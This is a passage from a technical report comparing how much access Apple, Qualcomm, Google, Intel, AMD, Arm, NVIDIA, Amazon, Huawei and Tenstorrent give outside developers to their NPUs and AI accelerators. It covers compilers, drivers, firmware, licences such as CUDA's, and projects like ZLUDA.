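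The built-in layer is slow on short sequences because ANEForge can't put it inside a larger program, so a full attention block has to run as five separate jobs. On an M5 Pro, with a sequence of 32 tokens, the block took 492 microseconds, while a version made from ordinary operations and compiled as one program took 92. For sequences of 512 tokens or more, ANEForge's automatic tuning selected the built-in layer, since the arithmetic then takes much longer than sending the jobs. If Apple's compiler used the layer itself, it could presumably fit the layer into a larger program and avoid the slowdown on short sequences.

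### Why capabilities are missing

The table sorts the main gaps by cause. "Withheld by software" means the engine can do something but Apple doesn't offer it to outside developers. The label doesn't imply a motive, because Apple may have had other priorities.

| Missing capability | Cause | Evidence | Available through direct access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a model to run only on the engine | Withheld by software | The engine runs complete models alone, but Apple's frameworks have no such setting | Yes |
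| Training | Withheld by software | Three projects built it from ordinary operations | Yes, with no gain in speed so far |
| Built-in fused attention layer | Withheld by software | Apple's compiler contains the layer but splits attention into separate operations | Yes, as a separate job |
| Finding the position of the largest value in a whole table, on the M1 | Withheld by software | The compiler rejects the usual request but accepts a lower-level description | Yes |
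| Reading the firmware's performance counters | Withheld by software | aned removes the request when it comes from an outside program | No |
| Three-dimensional convolution | Never implemented in the compiler | The compiler recognises the operation but can't translate it for any chip | No |
| Input sizes that vary from run to run | Never completed in software | The compiler has a system for them that the runtime doesn't use | Only by preparing several fixed sizes |
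| bf16 arithmetic | Absent from the silicon | The engine calculates in fp16, and Core ML converts bf16 before sending it | No |
| Data-dependent control flow | Absent from the silicon | The chip follows a graph fixed at compilation | Only with a fixed number of repetitions |
| Resident state that the engine updates in place, on the M1 | Absent from the silicon | The M1 lacks the circuit, which later chips have | By reusing one block of memory for output and input |

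The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. For training, it is about as strong as it could be, because people have trained models on the Neural Engine. The entry for three-dimensional convolution is less certain, because outsiders can't test whether the circuitry is also inadequate. Much of the evidence that the features listed as absent from the silicon are really missing comes from Apple's decompiled software. On the M1, for example, every function that would set up the circuit for in-place updates stops with a message that the chip doesn't support it. Apple would have little reason to write that if the circuit were there.

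A missing circuit also matters less when there is a substitute. Bryngelson kept a running total on the M1's engine by making the output of each run the input of the next, and the total went 1, 2, 3, 4 without the CPU resending anything. Control flow is harder to work around. Many numerical methods repeat a calculation until the error is small enough, but the engine can't use the error to determine whether to continue. ANEForge instead runs a fixed number of repetitions, for example 40, which wastes work on easy problems and may not be enough for hard ones.

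Singh concludes from the project that "the barrier has always been software support, not hardware capability". The claim is about training, and it is right in the narrow sense that the engine can train a network. Doing so required no entitlement or new circuit, and Apple could presumably offer training through Core AI on chips that people already own.

The claim is too strong as a general account of the engine's limits. Three of the ten gaps in the table come from the hardware itself, including the lack of bf16, which matters particularly for training. A bf16 number takes up 16 bits, like an fp16 number, but it covers nearly the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number, so gradients rarely round to zero or overflow. Support for bf16 would make much of these projects' rescaling unnecessary.

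Low precision limits inference too. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion usually run their network twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and amplify the difference between the two results. That difference is a fraction of a percent, smaller than the error fp16 introduces. ANEForge can run the network once with reasonable accuracy, but Bryngelson could not get the full process to work entirely on the engine, and better access to the same chip wouldn't fix this.

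It is harder to say whether software or hardware keeps training slow. Moving work from the CPU to the engine is a software problem, and Bryngelson has largely solved it for small networks. But each job still has a fixed overhead. On an M5 Pro it is at least 74 microseconds, whether the program contains one small operation or 128, so developers can reduce its effect by putting more work into each program. On an M1, the round trip through the firmware accounts for about 130 microseconds of the overhead. Apple might be able to shorten that by rewriting the firmware, or the chip might take most of that time to wake up and move data. Bryngelson couldn't break the 130 microseconds down further because Apple doesn't let outside programs use the firmware's timing tool.

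## How other phone and PC chip makers handle access to their NPUs

Qualcomm lets outside developers run their own machine code on the NPU in many Android phones, which Apple doesn't allow on its Neural Engine. Both companies' NPUs share a chip with a CPU and a GPU, run on a phone battery and are used by third-party apps. Qualcomm's example makes it harder to argue that these conditions require Apple to block such code.

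Qualcomm accounted for 58 percent of worldwide shipments of chips for on-device AI in 2025, according to an estimate cited in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Running a finished model on Hexagon

Qualcomm's NPU, Hexagon, has a scalar core that runs ordinary code, vector units (HVX) that process 128 bytes at a time, and a matrix unit (HMX). Hexagon v79, the version in the Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, has six vector units, one matrix unit and 8 MB of fast local memory.

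Most app developers only need a toolkit that accepts a finished model. Qualcomm (2026) released one called GenieX in June under an open-source licence (BSD-3-Clause). GenieX can run models through AI Engine Direct, Qualcomm's proprietary runtime, or llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Qualcomm describes AI Engine Direct as typically faster, but it accepts only models that Qualcomm has compiled in advance, while llama.cpp accepts any model in its own GGUF file format.

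With llama.cpp, developers can pin a model to the NPU, the GPU or the CPU. Qualcomm also provides a "hybrid" setting that splits work between the NPU and the CPU, and recommends it as the fast option. Yang and colleagues ran whole models on the NPU of a OnePlus 13T, a retail phone, and made sure no operation fell back to the CPU. Apple's Core AI has no setting for this.

### What unsigned code may do on a retail phone

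Developers can write their own code for Hexagon with Qualcomm's *Hexagon NPU SDK*, which requires a login to download. Qualcomm intends it for device manufacturers and independent software companies. The base kit contains tools to build, debug, profile and sign programs, according to Qualcomm (2024).

Code signing used to be the main obstacle for outside developers. Qualcomm required the phone's manufacturer to authorise each piece of outside code before a commercial phone would load it (Qualcomm, 2015), so a small developer would have needed an agreement with every manufacturer. Qualcomm later relaxed this requirement for general computing. On chips that support unsigned code, outside developers can now run it in a sandbox, a restricted process with few privileges.

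An app that uses the sandbox contains a program for the CPU and a library for Hexagon. When the CPU program calls a function in the library, a system called FastRPC packs up the arguments and the driver shares the relevant memory with the NPU. The driver then sends Hexagon a short message and waits. On the NPU, matching code unpacks the arguments, calls the function and returns the result. Qualcomm publishes the source of the FastRPC library that apps use, and the driver is also open source.

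If the phone's maker has configured the connection to the NPU as secure, that driver lets an untrusted app open only an unsigned session. If the chip doesn't support unsigned sessions, the driver refuses the app. A program can check for support in advance.

In version 3.5.1 of the kit, unsigned code in the sandbox could create threads and timers, use the vector units and the fast local memory, and adjust the clock frequency. It couldn't use certain drivers, including one that streams data from the camera, and Qualcomm capped its priority and limited it to 128 threads. Those limits may have changed since. By default, the digital signal processor (DSP) version of Qualcomm's own AI runtime also uses an unsigned session. (Hexagon was originally a DSP.) On Apple's devices, by contrast, some system programs have entitlements that outside apps can't get.

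Outsiders can also work around some limits. According to llama.cpp's *Hexagon backend developer details*, each session can use only about 3.5 GB of memory, which is too little for many language models. llama.cpp therefore opens several sessions and splits the model between them, as if the phone had several NPUs. In one example, it split GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion weights, across four sessions on a device with 16 GB of memory and generated 18 tokens a second. Qualcomm's engineers helped write this code, which llama.cpp labelled experimental when it first appeared.

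Qualcomm's *Windows DSP Library Loading Tutorial* describes a separate check on Windows laptops, which uses a digitally signed catalogue file to authenticate the libraries that an app loads onto the NPU. Signed libraries may be in a folder named "unsigned", because the folder's name refers to the type of session. Qualcomm can therefore be stricter on a laptop than on a phone.

### Which instructions Qualcomm documents

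Qualcomm has published manuals for Hexagon's scalar and vector instructions for years. Qualcomm (2022), for example, covers the vector instructions of the v73 generation. The matrix unit does most of the heavy arithmetic, but Qualcomm (2026) did not release its first manual for the matrix instructions until 19 March 2026. In September 2025, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) still relied partly on reverse engineering to describe the unit.

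The manual is detailed enough to work through the 1,024 by 1,024 multiplication from the start of this report. The matrix unit handles fp16 numbers in blocks of 32 by 32, which take up 2 KB each. One multiply instruction can multiply a row of 32 blocks from the first matrix by a column of 32 blocks from the second, adding up the products in 37-bit cells to produce one block of the result. The result has 1,024 blocks, so the multiplication takes 1,024 of these instructions. After each one, a second instruction rounds the totals to fp16 and a third writes the block to local memory. The second instruction can also scale the totals, add a constant, or replace negative values with zero, which is a common step in neural networks.

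The manual also lists the layout rules, such as which addresses must be multiples of 2,048 bytes. Kumaresan had to discover similar rules for the Neural Engine from failed compilations and corrupted results.

The matrix unit supports several number formats, but Qualcomm's manual documents only fp16. The omission is significant for language models on phones, which usually store their weights in 4 or 8 bits. Programmers can convert those weights to fp16 on the vector units first, but this takes time and may leave some of the chip's speed unused.

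Qualcomm promises that basic matrix instructions will work on both older and newer versions of the chip, but not that the results will match to the last bit. This lets Qualcomm change how the circuit rounds numbers without breaking outsiders' existing programs. llama.cpp added support for the matrix unit in the same month the manual was released.

### Open compute kernels and an open compiler

Qualcomm has also opened some of the software that turns a model into Hexagon instructions. It worked with Google's engineers to add compute kernels for Hexagon's vector units to XNNPACK, an open library that several AI frameworks use. Qualcomm (2026) tested them on a Samsung Galaxy S24 and found that many complete models ran 5 to 10 times faster than with scalar code. Scalar code is a weak baseline, and these kernels don't use Hexagon's matrix unit. Qualcomm recommends its own toolkits for commercial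 products and doesn't intend the open library to match their energy efficiency or range of operations.

*Hexagon-MLIR* (Absar, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the more ambitious release, an open compiler that accepts PyTorch models and compute kernels written in Triton, a Python-like language that many researchers already use for GPUs. A researcher can therefore write a new operation and compile it for Hexagon without waiting for Qualcomm to add it to a library.

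Much of the compiler's work is keeping data in the fast local memory. In one of the paper's examples, a compute kernel applies the GELU function, a smooth curve used in many language models, to 1,048,576 numbers. These take up 4 MB, so the compiler divides them into four 1 MB slices. It copies one slice into local memory, spreads the calculation across the vector units and writes out the result. It can also arrange for the chip to fetch the next slice while working on the current one. The compiler can merge consecutive operations so that intermediate results never go back to main memory.

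Hand-written assembly code is still faster for single operations, as Absar and colleagues acknowledge, but a researcher can use a slower version to find out whether an idea works.

Qualcomm has opened only parts of its Hexagon‑MLIR compiler stack and describes the release as an early developer preview. It had tested the compiler on three generations of Hexagon by February 2026. The compiler uses HexKL, a Qualcomm library, for matrix multiplication, according to Qualcomm's *Compile Triton & PyTorch for Hexagon NPU with Open Source Hexagon‑MLIR* (2026). The company presents the open compiler as a complement to its commercial tools.

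The lowest software layer is still closed. Hexagon runs a proprietary operating system, QuRT, which Check Point Research describes as signed, so outsiders can't substitute their own. Debian, a Linux distribution, reproduces a Qualcomm licence agreement for the Hexagon binaries that limits what recipients may do with them. On a retail phone, Hexagon is at level 4. It meets much of level 5, but its matrix documentation is incomplete, and few phone owners can replace the driver even though the driver's source is public.

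### Google, MediaTek and Samsung

Google's approach varies by chip. Its Pixel phones contain a small accelerator related to the ones in its data centres. In 2025, outside developers had to apply to an experimental programme to get the tools for compiling their own models for it. Google publishes the source code for the driver and much of LiteRT, the framework that apps call, but not for the compiler.

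The Edge TPU, which Google has sold on small Coral boards and USB sticks since 2019, is easier to get started with. Anyone can download the compiler, which lists the operations that will run on the accelerator. Google opened the runtime and the driver but kept the compiler closed, so developers can't add operations the compiler doesn't support. In October 2025, Google went much further with Coral NPU, an open design for a very low-power accelerator based on the public RISC-V instruction set. Chip makers can use and modify the design, but it is meant for devices such as earbuds and watches, and Google didn't open the Pixel's accelerator along with it.

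MediaTek's NeuroPilot and Samsung's Exynos AI Studio convert finished models to run on the companies' phone chips. In 2025, their compilers and firmware were closed, and neither company offered app developers a documented language for writing compute kernels for the NPU. MediaTek reserved some of its tools for business partners. Android runs on Linux, and the Linux licence generally requires companies to release source code for the drivers they build into it. The drivers are therefore more open, but their source code is of limited use without a compiler.

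### Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel has published the source code for nearly all the software for the NPU in its laptop chips. Linux has included the driver since 2023, and the runtime layer and compiler are also open source, but the firmware comes only as a binary. Anyone can download the OpenVINO toolkit without applying for access.

Even so, Intel's NPU is only at level 3. Developers can require a model to run on it, but Intel doesn't document the machine instructions of the NPU's programmable cores or provide a supported language for writing compute kernels. Qualcomm has open-sourced less of its compiler but gives outsiders more control over the chip, so access to source code and access to the hardware are worth judging separately.

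Outside developers can program AMD's NPU directly, except for its signed firmware. They can write a C++ program for each small processor in the NPU, which is based on a design called XDNA, and use open tools to specify how data moves between the processors. AMD also has a simpler Windows toolkit that takes a finished model, and most app developers probably use that.

Arm designs NPUs but leaves other companies to build the chips. Its Ethos-U series goes mainly into small devices such as cameras and sensors. Arm publishes the compiler, called Vela, the driver, and the definitions of the commands that the NPU accepts. Ethos-U has no operating system of its own and carries out a list of commands from the driver. Outsiders could write a replacement for Vela, but they couldn't add arbitrary operations, because the hardware has a fixed set of functions. Some of the Neural Engine's missing features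 are also due to hardware limits.

### What the comparison supports

The table lists the highest access level each vendor supports. The entries for Google's phones, MediaTek and Samsung are less certain than the others. They describe 2025, and those companies may have given outsiders more access since then.

| NPU | Level | Compiler | Runtime | Driver | Firmware | Who can get the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
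| Apple Neural Engine | 2 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Any Apple developer |
| Qualcomm Hexagon, on retail phones | 4 | Partly open | Open and closed versions | Open | Closed, signed | Anyone; the lower-level kit needs a login |
| Google Pixel | 2 or 3 | Closed | Partly open | Open | Closed | Approved applicants (2025) |
| Google Edge TPU | 3 | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Anyone |
| MediaTek and Samsung | 2 or 3 | Closed | Closed | Source usually released | Closed | Registered developers; partners only for some MediaTek tools |
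| Intel NPU | 3 | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Anyone |
| AMD XDNA | 5, apart from firmware | Open and closed versions | Open | Open | Closed, signed | Anyone |
| Arm Ethos-U | 5, with fixed functions | Open | Open | Open | None on the NPU | Anyone |

Several companies sell NPUs with an open compiler and driver, so an NPU can work with those layers open. The table has much less evidence that firmware can be opened too, because every vendor listed whose NPU needs firmware keeps it closed, including AMD, which has opened almost everything else. There may be a good technical reason for this, or the companies may only share an interest in control.

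The open examples may not face the same demands as an iPhone. AMD's and Intel's NPUs are mostly in laptops, which have much larger batteries. Ethos-U often runs on very little power, but many of the devices that contain it run only the manufacturer's own software, so Arm doesn't have to worry as much about one app reading another's data or taking over the accelerator. If these were the only open examples, Apple could reasonably reply that phones are different.

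Hexagon is a much closer match. It runs in phones with small batteries and apps from many developers, and Qualcomm has built protections for those conditions. The sandbox keeps outside code away from the camera driver and limits that code's priority. A camera that takes 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each, so it can't wait for a chatbot to finish a long answer. Qualcomm's *HTP Yielding and Pre-Emption* describes how a higher-priority program can take over resources such as the local memory and start immediately. llama.cpp normally keeps that memory for a whole session, but its matrix-unit update includes code to rebuild its tables after another program takes the memory. This is good evidence that open access and urgent jobs can coexist on a phone, although it doesn't show how often a camera still misses a frame.

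Battery life is harder to protect. Unsigned code on Hexagon can adjust the clock frequency, so a badly written app could presumably drain the battery faster. But an app can also drain the battery by using the CPU or GPU, and Apple lets developers program both.

A better defence of Apple's position is that Qualcomm's Hexagon is a different kind of processor from the Neural Engine. Hexagon runs ordinary threads under its own operating system, and its virtual memory lets system software control which parts of memory each program can reach. The Neural Engine follows a fixed graph of operations, so Apple couldn't simply copy Qualcomm's sandbox. It might have to check each outside program before the engine runs it, which would take engineering work and could introduce security flaws.

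That defence applies to levels 4 and 5, where outsiders supply their own code or compiler. It doesn't explain why Apple stops at level 2, because a developer who could require the Neural Engine would still use Apple's compiler, driver and firmware. Intel and Qualcomm already let developers choose the NPU in this way.

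## How data-centre accelerators are controlled

All six data-centre vendors compared here let outsiders write compute kernels, which puts their accelerators at level 4 or higher. That is at least two levels above the Neural Engine, probably because companies that train models on thousands of accelerators usually want to tune the software themselves. The vendors differ in how much they disclose about the layers beneath the programming language, and in whether customers can buy the hardware or only rent it.

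### NVIDIA's two-step compiler

NVIDIA released CUDA, its platform for programming its GPUs, in 2007. Developers usually write in an extended version of C++. Like Apple's guide to Metal, NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* uses the example of a compute kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread calculates its position in the lists, checks that it isn't past the end, and adds the two numbers there. The threads run in blocks, so adding 1,000 pairs of numbers with 256 threads per block takes four blocks. If blocks, threads and pairs are all numbered from zero, thread 10 of block 3 adds pair 3 × 256 + 10 = 778. The last 24 threads are past the end of the lists and do nothing.

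NVIDIA's compiler turns this code into machine instructions in two steps. It first produces PTX, an intermediate language that resembles assembly code but is designed for a processor that nobody makes. A program called ptxas then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular GPU. NVIDIA documents PTX thoroughly in *PTX ISA* (2026), which has chapters on its syntax, its instructions and the rules for sharing memory between threads.

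The second step can happen when the program runs, because NVIDIA's driver also contains a PTX compiler. A developer might ship an application with PTX and machine code for chip versions 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6. On a version 8.9 chip, the application can use the 8.6 code. Machine code for one major version doesn't run on the next, so on a version 9.0 chip the driver compiles the PTX instead. An application built for NVIDIA's Turing chips in 2018 can therefore run on a Blackwell chip from 2025, even though the two have different instruction sets.

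### Why a closed instruction set still allows level 4

NVIDIA publishes much less about the real machine instructions. Its *CUDA Binary Utilities* lists them for recent generations but describes each in only a few words. It describes both HMMA, which multiplies fp16 matrices, and DMMA, which multiplies matrices of 64-bit numbers, as "Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". On Blackwell, FADD, FADD2 and FADD32I are all "FP32 Add". Anyone writing a replacement for ptxas would also need to know how each instruction is encoded in bits and how long the chip takes to execute it. The developers of Mesa, a collection of open graphics drivers, read the PTX manual for hints about the hardware, according to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*. For example, the PTX instruction redux is almost the same as the machine instruction of that name.

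The lists also show how freely NVIDIA changes the instructions between generations. Hopper has an instruction called BMMA for multiplying matrices of single bits. BMMA is missing from the integer instructions listed for Blackwell, which has a new instruction for 4-bit floating-point matrices.

Developers can mostly ignore these changes because they write in PTX or a higher-level language. Other companies' compilers can target PTX too. For example, the compiler for Triton, a Python-like language, generates PTX for NVIDIA's GPUs. Experts sometimes write PTX by hand for a loop that will run billions of times.

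Apple's compiler for the Neural Engine also accepts an intermediate language, but only NVIDIA documents its language and accepts programs written in it from anyone. A vendor can therefore redesign its instructions with every generation and still offer level 4.

Under this arrangement, outsiders can't tell ptxas, NVIDIA's compiler, exactly which registers to use or how to order the machine instructions, so they depend on it to make good choices. Some have worked out the instruction encodings and written their own assemblers, which NVIDIA doesn't support. Programs built with these assemblers still run because NVIDIA's driver, unlike Apple's driver for the Neural Engine, doesn't require them to be signed.

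Most developers never write a compute kernel and instead call NVIDIA's libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for common neural-network operations. NVIDIA distributes both only in compiled form, so outsiders can't read the source code to see why they are fast. NVIDIA lists some of its other libraries as open projects, including CUTLASS, a set of templates for fast matrix multiplication, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. A researcher with a new kind of matrix operation can start from CUTLASS and change it.

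### What NVIDIA has opened

NVIDIA's Linux driver has two parts. One runs in the operating-system kernel and controls the hardware. The other runs in each application and includes the CUDA functions and the PTX compiler.

In May 2022, NVIDIA published the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel under two open licences, beginning with support for data-centre GPUs. The company said this would help developers integrate the driver with Linux, find bugs and contribute fixes. For Blackwell and later GPUs, NVIDIA now supports only the open version. The part that runs inside each application remains closed and is the same whichever version the user installs.

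The open code also depends on closed firmware. It works only on Turing and later chips because they contain a GPU System Processor, a small processor that initialises and manages the GPU. NVIDIA supplies this processor's firmware as a signed binary. According to instructions that Debian reproduces, developers who change the open code must still use it with this firmware and the closed part of the driver. A cloud company can therefore examine how the driver allocates memory or fix a conflict with its version of Linux, but it can't run CUDA without NVIDIA's closed software. An NVIDIA employee confirmed in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* that the company recommends this combination of open and closed code for production use.

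The second layer NVIDIA opened was higher in its software stack. CUDA 13.1 introduced Tile IR, an intermediate language that describes operations on whole blocks of numbers ("tiles") instead of the work of single threads. NVIDIA's compiler decides how to divide each operation among the threads and matrix units. An engineer on NVIDIA's compiler team, who goes by grypp online, says NVIDIA released the compiler on 1 December 2025 and opened the language on 19 December.

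The release includes the definition of the language, Python tools for generating it, a binary format and a set of conformance tests, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*. Anyone may reuse the code under the Apache licence, but NVIDIA doesn't accept outside contributions. The slides *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) present the open format as a natural target for other compilers and languages. An experimental package for the Julia language already uses it. NVIDIA's driver or a closed compiler called tileiras still does the final translation from Tile IR to machine code. NVIDIA has made it easier for others to write software for its chips, but has kept the part that a rival would need to generate good machine code for them.

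### The CUDA licence

NVIDIA also uses its licence to limit where CUDA programs run. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which accompanies CUDA 13.3, bars users from reverse engineering the toolkit, and from decompiling or disassembling its output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". It allows developers to build applications with the toolkit "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". NVIDIA can end a developer's licence if the developer joins a legal proceeding against the company over the toolkit, or if NVIDIA stops offering the toolkit in the developer's country. NVIDIA has since released *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, whose terms could differ.

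The clause on translation layers appeared on NVIDIA's website in 2021 and has been in the files that developers install since CUDA 11.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*. The files for versions 11.4 and 11.5 didn't contain it.

The wording covers compiled programs, so a rival can still start from source code. Someone who has the source of a CUDA program can compile it with another company's compiler, without translating any output from NVIDIA's toolkit. AMD's HIP, Spectral Compute's SCALE and Moore Threads' Musify all work this way.

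The clause applies less clearly to someone who downloads a finished CUDA program and runs it on an AMD GPU through a translation layer, because that person may never have accepted the toolkit's licence. NVIDIA also documents the PTX language, so a lawyer could argue that translating it isn't reverse engineering. The clause may be more effective at restricting developers, because a company that builds software with NVIDIA's toolkit can't safely advertise that the same files run on AMD GPUs.

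### ZLUDA

ZLUDA is the best-known attempt to run compiled CUDA programs on other chips. It replaces the library that connects a program to NVIDIA's driver, so the program can make its usual calls. ZLUDA then translates the PTX inside the program into machine code for the other GPU. This is feasible because the PTX manual is public. A program that contained only NVIDIA machine code would be harder to translate, because NVIDIA barely documents those instructions.

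Andrzej Janik started the project in 2020, while working at Intel, to run CUDA programs on Intel GPUs. Intel asked Janik to take it down while the company evaluated it, then decided there was "no business case", according to Tom's Hardware's *Software allows CUDA code to run on AMD and Intel GPUs*. Janik left Intel and worked on a version for AMD under contract, but AMD also decided there was no business case.

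AMD stopped paying for Janik's work on ZLUDA in 2024, and he published the code, as the contract apparently allowed. That August, AMD reversed its position and had the code withdrawn. NVIDIA made no legal challenge, according to *Open-Source AMD GPU Implementation Of CUDA "ZLUDA" Has Been Taken Down*. Janik had to rebuild the program without the AMD-funded code, and found an undisclosed sponsor later that year.

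That funding has also ended. Janik released version 6 on 29 June 2026 and now works on ZLUDA as a hobby, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. The new version improves support for PyTorch, but its main addition is for old games that use NVIDIA's PhysX effects, work Janik finds more entertaining. ZLUDA's *FAQ* lists AMD's Radeon RX 5000 series and newer as supported but excludes server-class GPUs, so ZLUDA is not much of an alternative for a data centre.

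The documented setbacks to ZLUDA all came from companies that stood to gain from it, though NVIDIA's licence may have worried sponsors. Intel and AMD may have concluded that a translator would always lag behind new versions of CUDA. They may also have preferred developers to write for their own platforms, since a program written in CUDA will usually run best on NVIDIA's chips.

### AMD's ROCm

AMD has developed ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, mostly as open source since 2016. AMD reasons that this lets customers inspect and fix the software themselves, and move their programs between vendors. ROCm's main language, HIP, is so close to CUDA that much of converting a program consists of changing names. For example, cudaMalloc, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes hipMalloc. AMD provides a tool that makes these changes automatically, though developers still have to rewrite code that relies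 on PTX or on details of NVIDIA's hardware.

Beneath HIP, AMD is much more open than NVIDIA. It publishes manuals for the machine instructions of its data-centre GPUs, and its compiler is based on LLVM, a widely used open compiler framework. The main libraries are open too, and the driver is part of Linux. Outsiders can replace any of these layers, so AMD's GPUs are at level 5 apart from their firmware. Tinygrad's developers have written their own driver for some AMD GPUs.

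Even that driver has to load AMD's firmware, which comes as signed binaries. Separate pieces of firmware start up the chip, control its power, move data and schedule jobs. Outsiders can report bugs in this firmware but can't fix them. This became a public dispute in early 2024, when tinygrad's founder, George Hotz, blamed the scheduling firmware for crashes on AMD's consumer GPUs and asked the company to open-source it. In April, AMD said it would publish documentation for the scheduler and then its source code. The documentation appeared later that year, but the source code apparently did not.

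### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

Google has used its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) since 2015 and rented them to outside customers since 2018. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, and a compiler called XLA turns it into a program for the TPU. In 2022, Google and several other companies announced that an open project, OpenXLA, would take over the compiler. They wanted frameworks and chips to share one compiler instead of needing one for each combination. The shared code doesn't include the part that generates TPU instructions. Google still supplies that part as a compiled library, libtpu, and doesn't publish a manual for the instructions.

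Developers can write their own compute kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. They divide the data into blocks and write the calculation for one block. Pallas can then fetch the next block during the calculation on the current one, as Qualcomm's open compiler does. This is level 4 access. As with NVIDIA's chips, a closed compiler translates a documented language, but Google labels Pallas experimental, so researchers can be less sure that a compute kernel written today will still compile in five years.

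Amazon has rented out Trainium, its accelerator for training, since 2022. For the first two years, developers mostly depended on Amazon's compiler. In September 2024, Amazon introduced the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based language for writing compute kernels. Its documentation describes the chip's memories and processing units in detail, and some of its functions correspond to individual machine instructions. One such instruction multiplies a block of numbers, up to 128 by 128, by another of up to 128 by 512. To multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, a developer can divide the result into 16 blocks of 128 by 512 and compute each with eight of these instructions, for a total of 128.

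Amazon announced in December 2025 that it was opening the NKI compiler and the software that connects Trainium to PyTorch. This would let developers see how their code becomes instructions and adapt the process. The compiler for complete models and the firmware remained closed. Trainium is still at level 4, but outsiders can get some of what level 5 requires from NKI's documentation.

Google and Amazon don't sell their accelerators the way NVIDIA does, though Google has begun to sell some. Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, said in December 2025 that the AI company Anthropic had placed two orders for complete racks of TPUs, worth 21 billion dollars in total. A university laboratory can't buy a single data-centre TPU card. Amazon announced the same month that it would install Trainium in customers' own data centres, but Amazon operates the equipment.

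Renting an accelerator limits customers even when its software is open. A customer who rents a TPU depends on Google to keep that generation available, whereas the owner of an AMD GPU can keep an old driver and firmware for as long as the card works.

### Huawei and Tenstorrent

Huawei's software for its Ascend accelerators, called CANN, includes a compiler, a runtime, libraries and a C++-based language for compute kernels. In August 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the company would open CANN to encourage outside developers and make Ascend easier to use. In September, Huawei gave a more detailed plan, with a deadline of 31 December. The company promised to release source code for most of CANN, but only to open the interfaces to the compiler and the virtual instruction set, which does the same job as PTX. Under this plan, others could generate programs for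 Ascend but Huawei would keep the final translation to itself, which puts Ascend at level 4.

Tenstorrent, a much smaller company that sells accelerator cards from about 1,000 dollars, has opened more of its stack than any other vendor here. Each of its processing cores contains five small processors based on the public RISC-V instruction set. Two move data, and three control the arithmetic unit. Developers program them in ordinary C++, for example by writing one program to fetch data and another to do the calculation. Tenstorrent publishes the compiler, the libraries, the driver and documentation of the machine instructions, and says this openness helps customers avoid depending on a single supplier. Its cards are at level 5.

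Tenstorrent has also published much of the firmware that manages its newer Blackhole cards, although it has released a few pieces, such as those that set up the memory, as binaries. None of the phone and PC vendors in the earlier comparison has opened the firmware on its NPU. Tenstorrent's cards show that an accelerator can work with most of its firmware open. They are weaker evidence that a large cloud company could safely do the same, because it has to protect its customers from one another, unlike an owner who runs only their own programs.

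The table shows the position in late 2026, but the entries for Google, Amazon and Huawei rely on 2025 announcements, and those companies may have opened more since.

| Accelerator | Level | Languages for compute kernels | Main closed layers | Can customers own it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | 4 | CUDA, PTX, Tile IR | Final compiler, main libraries, part of the driver, firmware | Yes |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | 5, apart from firmware | HIP, machine code | Firmware | Yes |
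| Google TPU | 4 | Pallas | TPU part of the compiler, runtime, firmware | Only some very large customers |
| Amazon Trainium | 4 | NKI | Compiler for complete models, firmware | No, but Amazon can install it on a customer's site |
| Huawei Ascend | 4 | Ascend C | Final compiler, firmware | Yes |
| Tenstorrent cards | 5 | C++ | A few pieces of firmware | Yes |

The vendors open software mostly to attract developers, which fits their choice of layers to open. Each new language or framework that can target a chip makes it more useful to customers. Very few customers would write their own firmware, so a vendor gains less by opening it, and even a modest security or commercial concern could keep it closed.

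## The technical reasons for keeping a stack closed

Chip makers often redesign their accelerators, which gives them a reason not to let outsiders write machine code. If iPhone apps contained the Neural Engine's machine instructions, Apple would have to keep those instructions working on every later chip or break the apps. A vendor can also cite security, the need to share one engine among many apps, battery life and the cost of support.

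### Machine instructions that change

Apple's compiler can build programs for 28 targets, according to *Cross-silicon targets*, a chapter of Bryngelson's guide. Apple has to support fewer engines than that, because four of the targets are for chips older than the A13 and three are test profiles that match no chip. Many of the others are versions of the same design with different numbers of cores.

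One compiler serves all the chips. It looks up each chip's limits in a table and then writes the program in that chip's format, as *Per-family code generation* explains. The format changes often. The patch width setting, for example, is at byte 512 of a task's description on the M1 and at byte 620 on the M5, and it had five other positions in between. A compiler that writes the setting in the wrong place overwrites something unrelated. Apple's own compiler makes this kind of mistake once, writing a setting for one format where the next format expects it.

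Changes in machine instructions between chips are a good reason not to let apps ship with machine code for Apple's Neural Engine, because iPhone owners can't recompile their apps for a new chip. AMD publishes the machine instructions of its data-centre GPUs even though they change, but its customers can recompile their programs for a new card.

The evidence is a much weaker justification for withholding every language from outsiders. A vendor can document an intermediate language and translate it for each chip, as NVIDIA does with PTX. Apple's compiler already works this way internally. Engines from the M3 onwards have an operation for calculating sines, while the M1's engine approximates them with a polynomial. A program that specifies a sine in the intermediate language works on both. ANEForge's *Cross-chip deployment* describes compiling a model for any generation of the engine from a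 single Mac.

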